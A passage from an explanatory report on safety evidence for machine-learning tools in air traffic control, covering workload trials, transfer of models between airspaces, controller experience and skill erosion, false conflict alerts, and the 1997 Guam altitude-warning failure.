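Even a proper no-worse-than test can pass a tool that increases workload if the measure doesn't respond to workload. The team can guard against this by including a run with extra traffic and checking that the score rises, a check the wristbands in the Spanish experiment would have failed.

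Small increases can also build up. If a provider introduces three tools one after another and compares each with the system just before it, workload could rise by almost 15 points without any tool exceeding its margin. Comparing each new tool with the original system avoids this build-up.

The tool can increase some controllers' workload even if the average doesn't show it. If the changes in the invented trial follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of controllers had an increase of more than 5 points. Some of these increases are ordinary variation between runs, but some could come from a particular group, such as less experienced controllers.

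### Peaks matter more than averages

A controller doesn't miss a conflict because the average workload over an hour was high. What matters is the workload at the moment when they needed to notice the conflict. Here are two invented sets of ISA ratings from a 40-minute run:

| | Ratings, one every five minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| With the tool | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 4, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

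The tool lowered the average but produced a period of excessive workload. This could easily happen if it dealt with the simple conflicts and then stopped, or if it made several doubtful suggestions at once. The quiet first 20 minutes might make that period worse, because a controller who has been paying less attention has to rebuild the traffic picture before dealing with the problem.

The team should therefore also report the highest rating in each run and how long workload stayed high. It should use the same number of ratings in every condition, since more ratings mean more chances of an extreme one. Even so, a rating every five minutes can miss a short peak. In the planted error described earlier, the two aircraft were closest only two and a half minutes after the controller's last chance to stop BAW123 below AEU666. The team can cover such moments by linking eye tracking or response times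 to the planted events.

### Predicting workload from traffic

Supervisors want to know about a peak in workload before it arrives, so that they can open another sector or bring in a second controller. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, tried to predict controllers' workload ratings from the traffic alone. At Arizona State University, six retired controllers each handled three simulated 25-minute runs of arrivals at Phoenix. One run had up to six aircraft and another up to 21. The third was as busy as the second but also had turbulence, a radio failure, a change of runway and aircraft short of fuel.

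The researchers represented the traffic as a graph, in which each aircraft is a point and the links between points carry the distances between aircraft. They combined horizontal and vertical distance into one number:

distance = √(d² + (0.005 × h)²)

Here d is the horizontal distance in nautical miles and h is the height difference in feet. Below 29,000 feet, a height difference of 1,000 feet counts the same as a horizontal distance of 5 nautical miles. A neural network received three minutes of these graphs, one every five seconds, and predicted the controller's workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

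| Run | Correct using aircraft count alone | Correct using the graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 31% | 55% |
| Heavy traffic | 31% | 74% |
| Heavy traffic with problems | 32% | 70% |

The improvement suggests that the arrangement of the aircraft matters as well as their number. But the controllers gave only 54 ratings, at 3, 12 and 21 minutes. The researchers filled in the values between them to produce several thousand examples. They also had to correct the controllers' ratings because the quality was poor. As with radar points from a single climb, the test was too easy unless the researchers kept neighbouring examples together in either the training set or the test set.

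The team used conformal prediction to show how uncertain each prediction was. This method gives a set of levels that should contain the true one in, say, 95 per cent of cases. It sets the threshold for including a level using calibration data, which the model did not train on. If the model gave the correct level a probability of at least 8 per cent in 95 per cent of the calibration cases, the set for a new case includes every level with a probability of at least 8 per cent. For example, if the model gives 12 per cent to level 3, 40 to level 4, 30 to level 5, 10 to level 6 and less than 8 to each of the others, the set is levels 3 to 6.

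The sets in the Arizona experiment typically contained about five of the seven levels. A supervisor can't do much with a prediction that workload will be somewhere between 2 and 6. In the two busy runs, where a warning would be most useful, the sets also contained the true level less often than they should have.

Conformal prediction guarantees its success rate only if the calibration data and the new data come from the same distribution. Pang and colleagues tested this assumption and took their extremely small p-values as support for it, but small p-values are evidence against it. The experiment was an early attempt with very little data, and its method is more useful than its predictions.

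Later researchers have tried other inputs and targets. *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction* (2025) models the commands controllers issue as well as their workload. *Synthetic TLX* uses simulated agents to forecast NASA-TLX scores. These forecasts could help designers compare early versions of a display, but a provider would still need scores from real controllers for its safety case.

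Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026), in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, forecast how many pairs of aircraft a controller will have to watch or separate. They studied one busy London sector, where most aircraft are climbing or descending. They used feedback from two controllers to adapt a program that identifies which pairs matter. On 50 new traffic samples, the program flagged 84 per cent of the aircraft the controllers considered relevant, and 84 per cent of its flags were correct.

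To make a forecast, their model estimates where each aircraft will be on its route, allowing for an error of about five minutes in its arrival time. It then looks up how often aircraft in those two places needed attention in the past:

expected pairs = sum of (chance A is on its segment × chance B is on its segment × past share of such pairs that mattered)

If each aircraft has a 40 per cent chance of being on its segment and 30 per cent of such pairs mattered in the past, those two segments add 0.048 to the total. The model repeats this calculation for every combination and can forecast up to 45 minutes ahead.

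On one day in May 2025, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of relevant pairs, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of the number of aircraft. This is an improvement, but the program that defined a relevant pair for the model also counted the pairs for the test. Henderson and colleagues describe the number of pairs as a proxy for workload, and nobody asked the controllers how busy they were. They still have to test the model on other days and with supervisors.

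### Spending the gain on more traffic

If a tool reduces controllers' workload, the provider will probably want to let more aircraft into the sector. Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues describe this workload as the main limit on how many aircraft the system can handle, so reducing it has commercial value. But the provider can't count the same reduction as both a safety margin and room for more traffic.

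Suppose a controller with 12 aircraft has a workload score of 50, and each extra aircraft adds 4 points. A tool lowers the score to 42. The provider then raises the limit to 14 aircraft, which brings the score back to 50. The extra traffic has used up the 8-point margin the tool created, and controllers are as busy as before.

Controllers are also worse off if the tool stops while they are handling 14 aircraft instead of 12. Their workload score would then be 58, assuming they are still as good at working unaided. Each new aircraft can conflict with all the others, so the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 66 to 91, or by 38 per cent. A trial with 12 aircraft can't show whether a controller would cope with that.

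The provider therefore needs another trial at the higher limit, including runs in which the tool fails at the busiest moment. It also needs a plan for reducing traffic after a failure. A traffic manager can delay aircraft that haven't taken off, but the controller still has to separate the 14 already in the sector.

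## Other regions and less experienced controllers

Suppose the resolution tool has passed its tests in the sector where BAW123 and AEU666 cross. The provider now wants to use it in a second sector, where several controllers qualified only last year. The software is the same, but it was tested on the first sector's traffic and mostly with experienced controllers. The provider needs a reason to believe that the test results also apply to the second sector's traffic and its newer controllers.

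### What changes between two airspaces

Sectors can differ in important ways that maps don't show, such as the letters of agreement between neighbouring air traffic centres. These letters fix the points and levels at which aircraft cross the boundary. If the second sector's letter requires departures to cross at flight level 280, crews there will level off at 280. A model trained on the first sector's steady climbs may predict that the aircraft will keep climbing.

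Radar update rates also differ between regions. An aircraft flying at 450 knots travels half a nautical mile between updates four seconds apart, but one and a half nautical miles if they are 12 seconds apart, so the tool will take longer to detect a turn when updates are less frequent. Weather matters because aircraft climb more slowly in hot air.

The traffic mix alone can make a safe tool unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool makes one unsafe suggestion in 20,000 for jets and one in 1,000 for turboprops. The overall rate is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its error rate:

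- First sector, 2 per cent turboprops: 0.98 × 0.00005 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.000069, or about one in 14,500
- Second sector, 30 per cent turboprops: 0.70 × 0.00005 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.000335, or about one in 3,000

The tool meets the requirement of one in 10,000 in the first sector but badly fails it in the second. The provider can calculate this before moving the tool if it has error rates for each group, but the calculation assumes that turboprops in the second sector fly like those in the first.

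A learned model can also depend on local geography. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 12 days of traffic around San Francisco Bay to predict about two minutes ahead. The model received positions measured from San Francisco airport, so it could learn that an aircraft at a certain place and heading is on final approach. It reproduced the shape of a published departure route without any charts. The same coordinates would mean something different at another airport. *FlowATC* also showed that the design works with less frequent position reports, but only after retraining.

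BADA, the standard general model of aircraft performance, does not account for local practices. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) attributes large errors in BADA's predictions of distance flown partly to local constraints and procedures. Pepper and colleagues trained their predictor on data from one airspace to capture these practices, so it will probably need new data elsewhere.

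### Training in one place and testing in another

The most direct test is to train a model at one site and measure its errors at another. *Amelia* (2024) reports this for aircraft moving on the ground at ten US airports. The model receives ten seconds of movement and predicts the next 20 or 50. Its developers trained one version for each airport, one on Chicago Midway alone and others on a growing number of airports. These are the average position errors over 20 seconds, in metres:

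| Test airport | Trained at the test airport | Trained only at Midway | Trained at seven airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 11.36 | 15.49 | 9.99 |
| New York JFK | 4.58 | 7.40 | 4.66 |
| New Orleans | 2.73 | 7.43 | 4.64 |
| Average of all ten | 6.38 | 10.52 | 6.28 |

The Midway model's average error was 65 per cent higher than that of the local models. Training on seven airports removed this gap in the ten-airport average, but seven of those ten airports had supplied the training data. At the other three, the error was lower than the local model's at Los Angeles, about the same at JFK, and 70 per cent higher at New Orleans, where it was twice as high over 50 seconds. The ten-airport average is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy at New Orleans.

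All these figures also use the closest of several predicted paths, so a controller who saw only one prediction would usually see a larger error. *DESCENT* (2026) presents a newer model tested on the same ten airports and reports results for randomly chosen aircraft and for those near possible conflict points. The results near conflict points are more useful for a safety case, because a random sample can include parked aircraft, which are easy to predict.

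Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Land Anywhere*, moved a model from Zurich to Dublin. It generates realistic landing paths for simulations and does not advise controllers. To limit its dependence on geography, they trained it on direction, speed, height and elapsed time instead of map positions. They then compared the shapes of generated and real paths at Dublin, where a lower score is better:

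| Training | Path error at Dublin |
|---|---|
| Zurich only | 118.2 |
| Zurich, then 5% of the Dublin data | 23.2 |
| Zurich, then 20% | 22.9 |
| Zurich, then all of it | 15.9 |
| Dublin only, all of it | 29.1 |

With no Dublin data, the transferred model's error was four times that of the Dublin-only model, despite the portable inputs. Adding five per cent of the Dublin data, at most about 1,000 landings, was enough for it to beat the Dublin-only model on this measure. It never quite did so on a measure of how well the whole mix of paths matched. The largest remaining errors were on rarely used approaches, such as those from the south-west. These errors shrank with more data but persisted even with all of it. If one landing in 200 came from the south-west, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five.

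Developers can remove some differences between sites by describing a model's inputs in physical terms. In *Model Generalization in Arrival Runway Occupancy Time Prediction by Feature Equivalences*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2022) predicted how long landing aircraft would stay on the runway at Washington National, Miami and Phoenix. A runway's name means nothing at another airport, so they replaced it with the runway's length, width, altitude and heading. They also replaced the aircraft type with its maximum landing weight.

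When only 10 to 40 per cent of an airport's data was available, adding data from another airport helped in four of six pairings. It never helped at Washington, where aircraft occupied the runway for 38 seconds on average, compared with 53 at Miami. The researchers suspect that the airports differ in ways the physical descriptions don't capture, but three days of data from each airport is very little evidence.

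Even a model trained locally may do much worse at one site than another, as the SafeOPS go-around models for Munich and Frankfurt did.

### Accents and unwritten local practice

A resolution tool could use speech recognition to pick up clearances from the radio, so that it doesn't work from an old one. Researchers measure recognition with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

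Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, tested models on Southeast Asian recordings and on ATCO2, a collection from international airports:

| Model | Error on ATCO2 | Error on Southeast Asian speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ATCO2 | 37.6% | 55.3% |
| Tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 57.4% | 9.8% |

The rows are not a fair comparison of the two models, because the models differ in size and one had 37 hours of local training speech while the other had two. But each model did much worse on speech from other regions. Accent is only part of the reason, because place names and phrases also vary.

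*Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (2020) reports more optimistic results. With more than 170 hours of training speech, performance differed little between accents, and the average error across four databases was 7.75 per cent. More data may therefore solve much of the problem if it includes the right accents, but Wee and colleagues point out that the public collections contain mostly Western-accented English.

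The error rate also counts every word equally. If the software transcribes "four" as "eight" in "climb flight level three four zero", only one word in six is wrong, but the mistake changes the level that keeps BAW123 below AEU666.

Tools can also be tested in artificial airspace, which takes fewer resources. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) describes a program that keeps aircraft apart by itself. Its developers tested it on three layouts that were not used in training: merging routes, merging routes followed by a crossing, and randomly generated routes. They also rotated the two fixed layouts at random, which would reveal whether the program had only learned compass directions.

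A new layout doesn't include a new letter of agreement or local controllers' habits, though. *Inferring Traffic Models in Terminal Airspace from Flight Tracks and Procedures* (2023) compares generated arrivals at Charlotte with a month of real ones. The generated arrivals lacked some of the real traffic patterns, partly because some aircraft seemed to follow none of the published procedures. A provider therefore needs recordings from the new site as well as its charts.

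Success at several sites also leaves considerable uncertainty about how a tool will perform elsewhere. If a tool meets its requirement at all ten sites where a provider tries it, the share of similar sites where it would fail could still be as high as 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. More flights at each site would not change that figure, because it depends on the number of sites.

### What MLEAP could measure

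Providers would save a lot of work if they could calculate from the data whether a tool will work in a new airspace. EASA's MLEAP project looked for methods that could help. The *MLEAP Final Report*, written by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The team tried academic methods and commercial tools, but none could isolate even a few of these factors. For example, a method might show that a data set looks unbalanced, but not whether the cause is the fleet, the weather or the labelling.

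One of MLEAP's three test applications was transcribing controllers' speech in several accents, including French and Chinese. The aim was a word error rate of 10 per cent whatever the accent. The methods for judging whether data were representative gave no helpful results on the speech data. The other two applications were finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, so MLEAP did not test a conflict or trajectory tool for controllers.

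The team also calculated upper limits on the generalisation gap. The limits were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. Such limits normally assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, and a move to another airspace breaks that assumption. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) derived a limit for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as conflict and no conflict, which does allow for a move:

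error at new site ≤ error at old site + difference between the inputs + smallest combined error of any one model

The last term is the lowest total error a single model of the same kind could achieve across both sites. It is large if the same inputs lead to different outcomes at the two sites, for instance because crews climb differently. A provider can't calculate it without recorded outcomes from the new site, so comparing inputs alone is not enough. The MLEAP team recommends combining statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and conformal prediction.

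### Checking live inputs

Once the tool is in use, software must check whether live traffic still falls within the operational design domain. EASA suggests that, before discussing detailed approval routes, authorities ask how a provider will detect data drift, a gradual change in the live data.

The simplest monitor checks each input against a permitted range, but a strange combination can pass it. Higher aircraft usually have a higher ground speed, for example. If z₁ and z₂ are an aircraft's height and speed, measured in standard deviations from the average, and ρ is the correlation between them, their combined distance from normal traffic is:

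D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.9. An aircraft that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both height and speed has a D² of about 2.4. One that is equally high but 1.5 standard deviations slower than average has a D² of 45. Both would pass a range check set at two standard deviations. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, only one aircraft in 1,000 has a D² above 13.8. A monitor with that limit would flag the slower aircraft and withhold suggestions that involve it.

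Withholding suggestions for aircraft outside the domain can also deprive the controller of suggestions for other aircraft nearby. The tool can't safely suggest a heading for BAW123 without a reliable prediction of where an unusual aircraft near it will go. If 2 per cent of aircraft fall outside the domain, a sector with 14 aircraft will contain at least one of them about a quarter of the time. In a thunderstorm many aircraft may leave the domain together, and the controller then loses the tool just as the work becomes harder. Trials should therefore include the loss of suggestions for some aircraft as well as a blank panel.

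An input monitor also does not detect changes in how aircraft behave when the inputs stay the same. If an airline tells its crews to climb more slowly, the climb rates change but the aircraft types, routes and heights do not. To detect this, the provider has to compare the predictions with what the aircraft did.

Detecting such a change can take a long time. Suppose the share of flights with errors above 300 feet a minute rises from its normal 1 per cent to 2 per cent. An alarm set three standard deviations above the normal count needs about 2,800 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the rise. A sector with 400 flights a day reaches that number in a week. If only one airline with 20 flights a day has changed its procedures, it takes 140 days, and including other airlines' flights in the count would make the change even harder to detect. The provider should therefore ask airlines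 and neighbouring centres to report new procedures rather than rely on statistics alone.

### Recalibrating the tool

If the tool does badly at the new site, developers can add a correction to its predictions or retrain it with local data. Alternatively, the tool can adjust each prediction as the flight develops. The method in *Fast Surrogate Models* keeps a set of possible trajectories for each aircraft and updates it from observations. Its errors in predicting when aircraft would finish climbing were 46 per cent lower than the baseline's, and 65 per cent lower for descents. Updating predictions in this way could reduce the need for local retraining, though it can't help much before an aircraft starts to climb.

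Retraining a model for one site can make it worse at another. Wee and colleagues describe an earlier Airbus speech model that made more errors on familiar accents after its developers trained it further on Chinese-accented speech. The provider has to repeat the tests at the original site after retraining if it uses one model everywhere, or make sure each control room runs the right model if it keeps a separate one for each site.

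In the EU and the UK, retraining changes the software and therefore the functional system, so the provider has to assess it. How much old evidence it can reuse depends on the change. A reasonable division would be:

| Change | Evidence that may still hold | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New route or boundary data that the tool reads | Most tests of the model | Checks of the new data; tests on affected routes |
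| Local correction to the predictions | Tests of the underlying model | Accuracy on later local traffic; effect on alerts |
| Retraining with local data | Requirements and development methods | All tests of the model; trials if its advice changes noticeably |
| Same model in a new sector | Tests of the software itself | Hazard analysis, tests on local traffic, trials with local controllers |

A provider that expects to recalibrate its model regularly can describe the procedure in the original safety case and set limits on how far the model may change. Updates within those limits need much less new argument, but they still need tests.

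The safety evidence for a tool can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If a neighbouring centre agrees a new crossing level, aircraft will start flying different profiles the next day. Somebody then has to check whether the evidence relied on the old agreement.

### What experience changes

Experience affects how controllers look for conflicts as well as how they judge advice. Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2009) argue in *A theory and model of conflict detection in air traffic control* that, through experience, controllers develop safety margins that favour safety over accuracy. A tool with one fixed margin could therefore seem too cautious to some controllers and not cautious enough to others.

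Controllers also learn when to doubt a particular tool. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* reports that they recognise awkward cases from their own experience or from colleagues, use their understanding of how the tool works, and compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. A new licence holder has the training and can ask colleagues, but has seen few of the awkward cases. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a UK controller recalls that at least half the potential conflicts one tool flagged were false, so controllers had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts".

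When a machine-learning tool first enters service, even experienced controllers don't know where it tends to fail. After the model is retrained, it may fail in different situations, so what controllers have learned about the old version could mislead them. The provider should tell them where the new version behaves differently.

Inexperienced people may gain more from memory aids. *ATCion* (2026) describes icons that show pilots the instructions they have just received by radio. Novice pilots read back 88.2 per cent of the content correctly with the icons, compared with 82.4 and 81.0 per cent in the other two conditions, and seemed to rely on the icons more than experienced pilots did. The participants were pilots, not controllers, and the icons repeated instructions instead of suggesting them.

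One of the clearest comparisons for wrong advice comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
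|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally when the advice was right, so a trial without planted errors would have shown hardly any difference between them. The most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the advice was wrong, but still made the wrong decision more than half the time. These percentages may not apply to controllers, who have a moving picture and can correct a decision later. Even so, the pattern is a strong reason to test every experience group with planted errors.

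The trials of learned tools described earlier don't make that comparison. JARVIS used only controllers with more than ten years' experience. ARTIMATION included professionals and students, but compared their opinions of the displays, not how often they caught wrong advice. The evidence has to come from older automation studies, including research that found complacency in experts as well as novices. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) cites a study of trust and awareness in twelve student controllers during a 16-week internship. A trial of a learned tool could usefully run for that long, because trust may change as people get used to the advice.

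Years of service are also an incomplete measure of experience. The Maastricht controllers in the study by Hagl and colleagues reported that unfamiliar sectors took more mental effort than their own. A veteran who has just moved to a sector may know little about its usual conflicts. The trial team should therefore record time on the sector and time with the tool as well as years with a licence.

### Whether long use erodes skill

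The more reliable the tool is, the less practice controllers get at working without it. If it is available 99.9 per cent of the time, a controller who works 1,000 hours a year will spend only about one hour without it.

Evidence on machine-learning tools again comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. But a decline within months is a reason not to wait several years before testing controllers.

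Thinking skills may fade faster than physical ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Controllers working without a resolution tool rely mostly on mental skills like these.

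To find out whether controllers lose skill, the provider has to measure their skill before introducing the tool. It could give them matched sets of simulated conflicts to resolve without the tool, then and again after six and twelve months. It should also test controllers in a similar unit that doesn't have the tool, because skill may change for other reasons. If the share of conflicts resolved in time falls from 98 to 95 per cent in the first unit and from 98 to 97 in the other, the tool probably lowered the share by two percentage points.

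This comparison doesn't work for trainees who start with the tool, because they have no earlier skill level to compare against. They may never fully learn to resolve conflicts alone. The provider can compare them with trainees who learned without the tool, or require everyone to pass a test without the tool before using it.

### Training and practice without the tool

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2015/340 covers controllers' licences and training. Newly trained controllers must complete unit training before they can work a sector without supervision. They first learn local procedures, then handle live traffic under an instructor, and finally have to pass an assessment for that unit.

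If the safety assessment of a change shows that qualified controllers need conversion training, they must complete it before they work in the changed environment. For the resolution tool, this training should cover the operational design domain and examples of wrong suggestions, as well as how to operate the display. It should also cover the situations in which the tool is known to perform poorly at that unit, which may differ from those at the site where developers built it.

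Refresher training must cover abnormal and emergency situations. Under the regulation, abnormal situations include degraded ones that controllers don't routinely experience and for which they have not developed automatic skills. The failure of a highly reliable tool fits this description well. The regulation does not specify how many hours controllers should practise without a particular tool, so the provider has to choose a figure and justify it.

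Results from the skill tests can provide that justification. If controllers still meet the standard after six months but not after twelve, practice once a year is not enough. Most of the practice should take place in a simulator, at the highest traffic level the sector allows with the tool, and should include cases where the tool freezes or gives wrong advice. Switching the tool off during quiet live periods is easy to arrange, but it gives controllers practice only with the easiest traffic.

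### Separate results for each group

The invented workload trial described earlier shows how an average can hide a group. The 16 controllers' scores fell by 3 points on average, which passed the test allowing a rise of up to 5. Now suppose that 12 of them were veterans, whose scores fell by 6 points on average, and four were trainees, whose scores rose by 6:

(12 × −6 + 4 × 6) / 16 = −3

If the standard deviation within each group is 11, the 95 per cent intervals are:

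| Group | Number | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 12 | −6 | −13.0 to +1.0 |
| Trainees | 4 | +6 | −11.5 to +23.5 |

The veterans' result passes the 5-point test. The trainees' interval is so wide that the tool could have made their work much easier or very much harder. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about trainees, although the overall result included them and looked acceptable. It also doesn't show that the two groups differ, because the interval for the 12-point difference between them runs from about −2 to +26.

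The team therefore has to recruit enough people in each group. If the tool has no effect on trainees' workload, a trial needs about 40 trainees to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the 5-point test. For the planted errors, each group needs at least 14 people, the number calculated earlier for a whole trial. If a group had only four trainees and all of them caught the first planted error, up to 53 per cent of trainees like them might still accept it.

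The team should set the required result for each group before the trial and require the tool to pass in every group. Good performance by veterans can't compensate for bad performance by trainees, because a new licence holder working the sector alone has no veteran there to catch the error. The published results should include the worst group's result, with its size and interval, as well as the average.

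This rule makes a good tool more likely to fail by chance. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing in each of three groups, it will pass in all three only about half the time. Restoring the overall chance to 80 per cent takes nearly 60 people in each group. Few units have that many trainees, so providers may have to combine trials from several units and consider again whether those units' sectors are alike.

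A provider that can't recruit enough trial participants can restrict the tool to the groups for which it has evidence. New licence holders would work without suggestions until they had passed an unaided test and a trial had covered controllers like them. If the provider has raised the sector's limit from 12 aircraft to 14 because of the tool, it will have to lower the limit again whenever a controller working without suggestions is on duty.

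## What older alerting tools did in service

Machine-learning tools for controllers have almost no service record, but conventional alerting tools have been in control rooms since the 1970s. The conventional tools follow fixed rules that an engineer can read line by line. Some still failed, usually because of how people had set them up, maintained them or learned to respond to them.

Accident investigators have documented a few of these failures almost second by second. Nobody writes a comparable report when an alert prompts a controller to turn an aircraft in time, so accident reports are good evidence of how a tool can fail but not of how often it fails.

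### Two alerts with fixed rules

Short-term conflict alert projects radar tracks a minute or two ahead and warns the controller if two aircraft are about to come too close. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, describes the version at Zurich. It displayed a warning two minutes before two aircraft were due to be within 6.5 nautical miles of each other and less than a set height apart. That height was 750 feet at levels where the vertical minimum was 1,000 feet. At night, a loudspeaker also gave a warning once the aircraft were within 6.5 nautical miles.

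Such an alert is designed to come late. In the crossing example, if BAW123 climbs at 700 feet a minute, Zurich's rule would alert the controller just as the aircraft passes flight level 340, too late to stop the climb at that level.

Minimum safe altitude warning alerts controllers when an aircraft is too close to the ground or heading that way. It compares each aircraft's reported and predicted heights with a stored map of safe altitudes. Near a runway it uses special rules, because a landing aircraft has to fly low. The FAA began adding the warning to its approach radar software in 1977.

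### How many alerts are false

Estimates of the share of useless alerts vary widely. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 conflict alerts at five US centres and classed 47 per cent as false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts en route and 44 per cent of those around airports were nuisance alerts, meaning they were of no use to the controller. For altitude warnings, their estimates were 91 per cent en route and 61 per cent around airports.

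The American accident investigator gives a much higher figure for conflict alerts, 81 to 87 per cent, in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). It draws on an FAA analysis of 607 alerts, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*. The difference seems to come from how people count. Around airports, 44 per cent of the alerts got no response from controllers. When controllers did act, they had acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. Counting those late alerts as nuisances too gives almost exactly the higher figures:

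- Around airports: 44 + (0.67 × 56) = about 81.5 per cent
- En route: 62 + (0.67 × 38) = about 87.5 per cent

A late alert is useless to a controller who has already turned the aircraft, but it shows that the software recognised a real conflict. A provider that sets a limit on false alerts therefore has to specify whether late alerts count as false, because the same tool could pass with a rate of 44 per cent or fail with a rate of 81 per cent, depending on the definition.

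The worst false-alarm rate comes from an upper-airspace system in West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed all 315 conflict alerts the system issued over 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

### Whether controllers stop responding

People may start to ignore an alarm that is often wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments that Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that false alarms also cause this behaviour in health care and in monitoring machinery. If controllers had responded as the laboratory participants did, they would have ignored roughly half of the alerts at the five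 US centres.

False alerts from older tools apparently did not make controllers less responsive to true ones. Wickens and colleagues used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or level, how long that took and whether separation was lost. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed responses to true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

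This last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. A participant who has only an alarm must decide whether to believe it, while a controller can check an alert at a glance on the radar display and often already knows about the conflict. The result is therefore reassuring about alerts that back up controllers who are still searching for conflicts themselves. It is much weaker evidence about tools that controllers rely on to find conflicts, where automation bias becomes a danger.

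The study also had limited power to detect an effect across centres because it covered only five. A correlation between their false-alert rates and response rates would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. All five centres handled en route traffic, so the result may not apply to towers, where aircraft routinely fly much closer together.

An alarm's sound may matter as well. The full paper on the West African alerts, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), considers a hypothetical system in which frequent false conflict alerts make the same sound as other alarms, and warns that controllers might start to ignore them all. A new tool that reuses an existing alarm sound could therefore make controllers less responsive to an older alert that works well, and a trial of the new tool alone would not detect this.

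### Guam, 1997: a warning somebody had switched off

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early on a night approach to Guam and hit a hill about 3 miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) attributes the accident mainly to the crew, but lists the FAA's decision to inhibit the altitude warning as a contributing factor.

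Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) was meant to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. It produced so many nuisance alerts that in 1993 the FAA prepared new settings, which suppressed every alert within 54 miles. This left only a ring one mile wide, which was less than 4 per cent of the original area and far from the runway. The settings came into use in February 1995 and were supposed to be temporary, but nobody had documented the agreement to make the change, according to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997).

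The FAA then missed several chances to restore the warning. In July 1995, its evaluators recorded that the warning was inhibited, but they classed this as information that needed no follow-up. A new version of the software in April 1996 kept the same settings, and a second evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention them.

After the accident, investigators ran a simulation with the original settings and found that the warning would have gone off 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time to prevent the accident. That is probably right, but the warning would have sounded in the approach control room when the crew were already on the tower's frequency. The approach controller would have had to call the tower, and the tower controller would have had to call the crew. At that moment the approach controller was on the phone to another centre, with about eight seconds of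 the call left. A different radar system in the same room did show a warning 6 seconds before impact, but the approach controller was no longer monitoring the flight.

The FAA could have found the nuisance-alert problem before the altitude warning entered service at Guam in 1990 by running it on a few weeks of local traffic and counting the alerts. After changing the settings, it could have flown an aircraft below the safe altitude, or fed in a simulated track, to see whether an alert appeared. These tests would not have been much harder then than they look now. By mid-October 1997, the FAA had flown such checks at 23 sites and found a previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina. Until then, its inspections of new radars did not have to include the altitude warning.

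But a test would only have confirmed what staff at Guam already knew. They also needed a deadline for ending the temporary settings and someone responsible for meeting it. The FAA restored the full warning, with adjusted settings, 17 days after the crash. It still produced about 18 nuisance alerts a day, which controllers could presumably work with.

### Überlingen, 2002: an alert lost during maintenance

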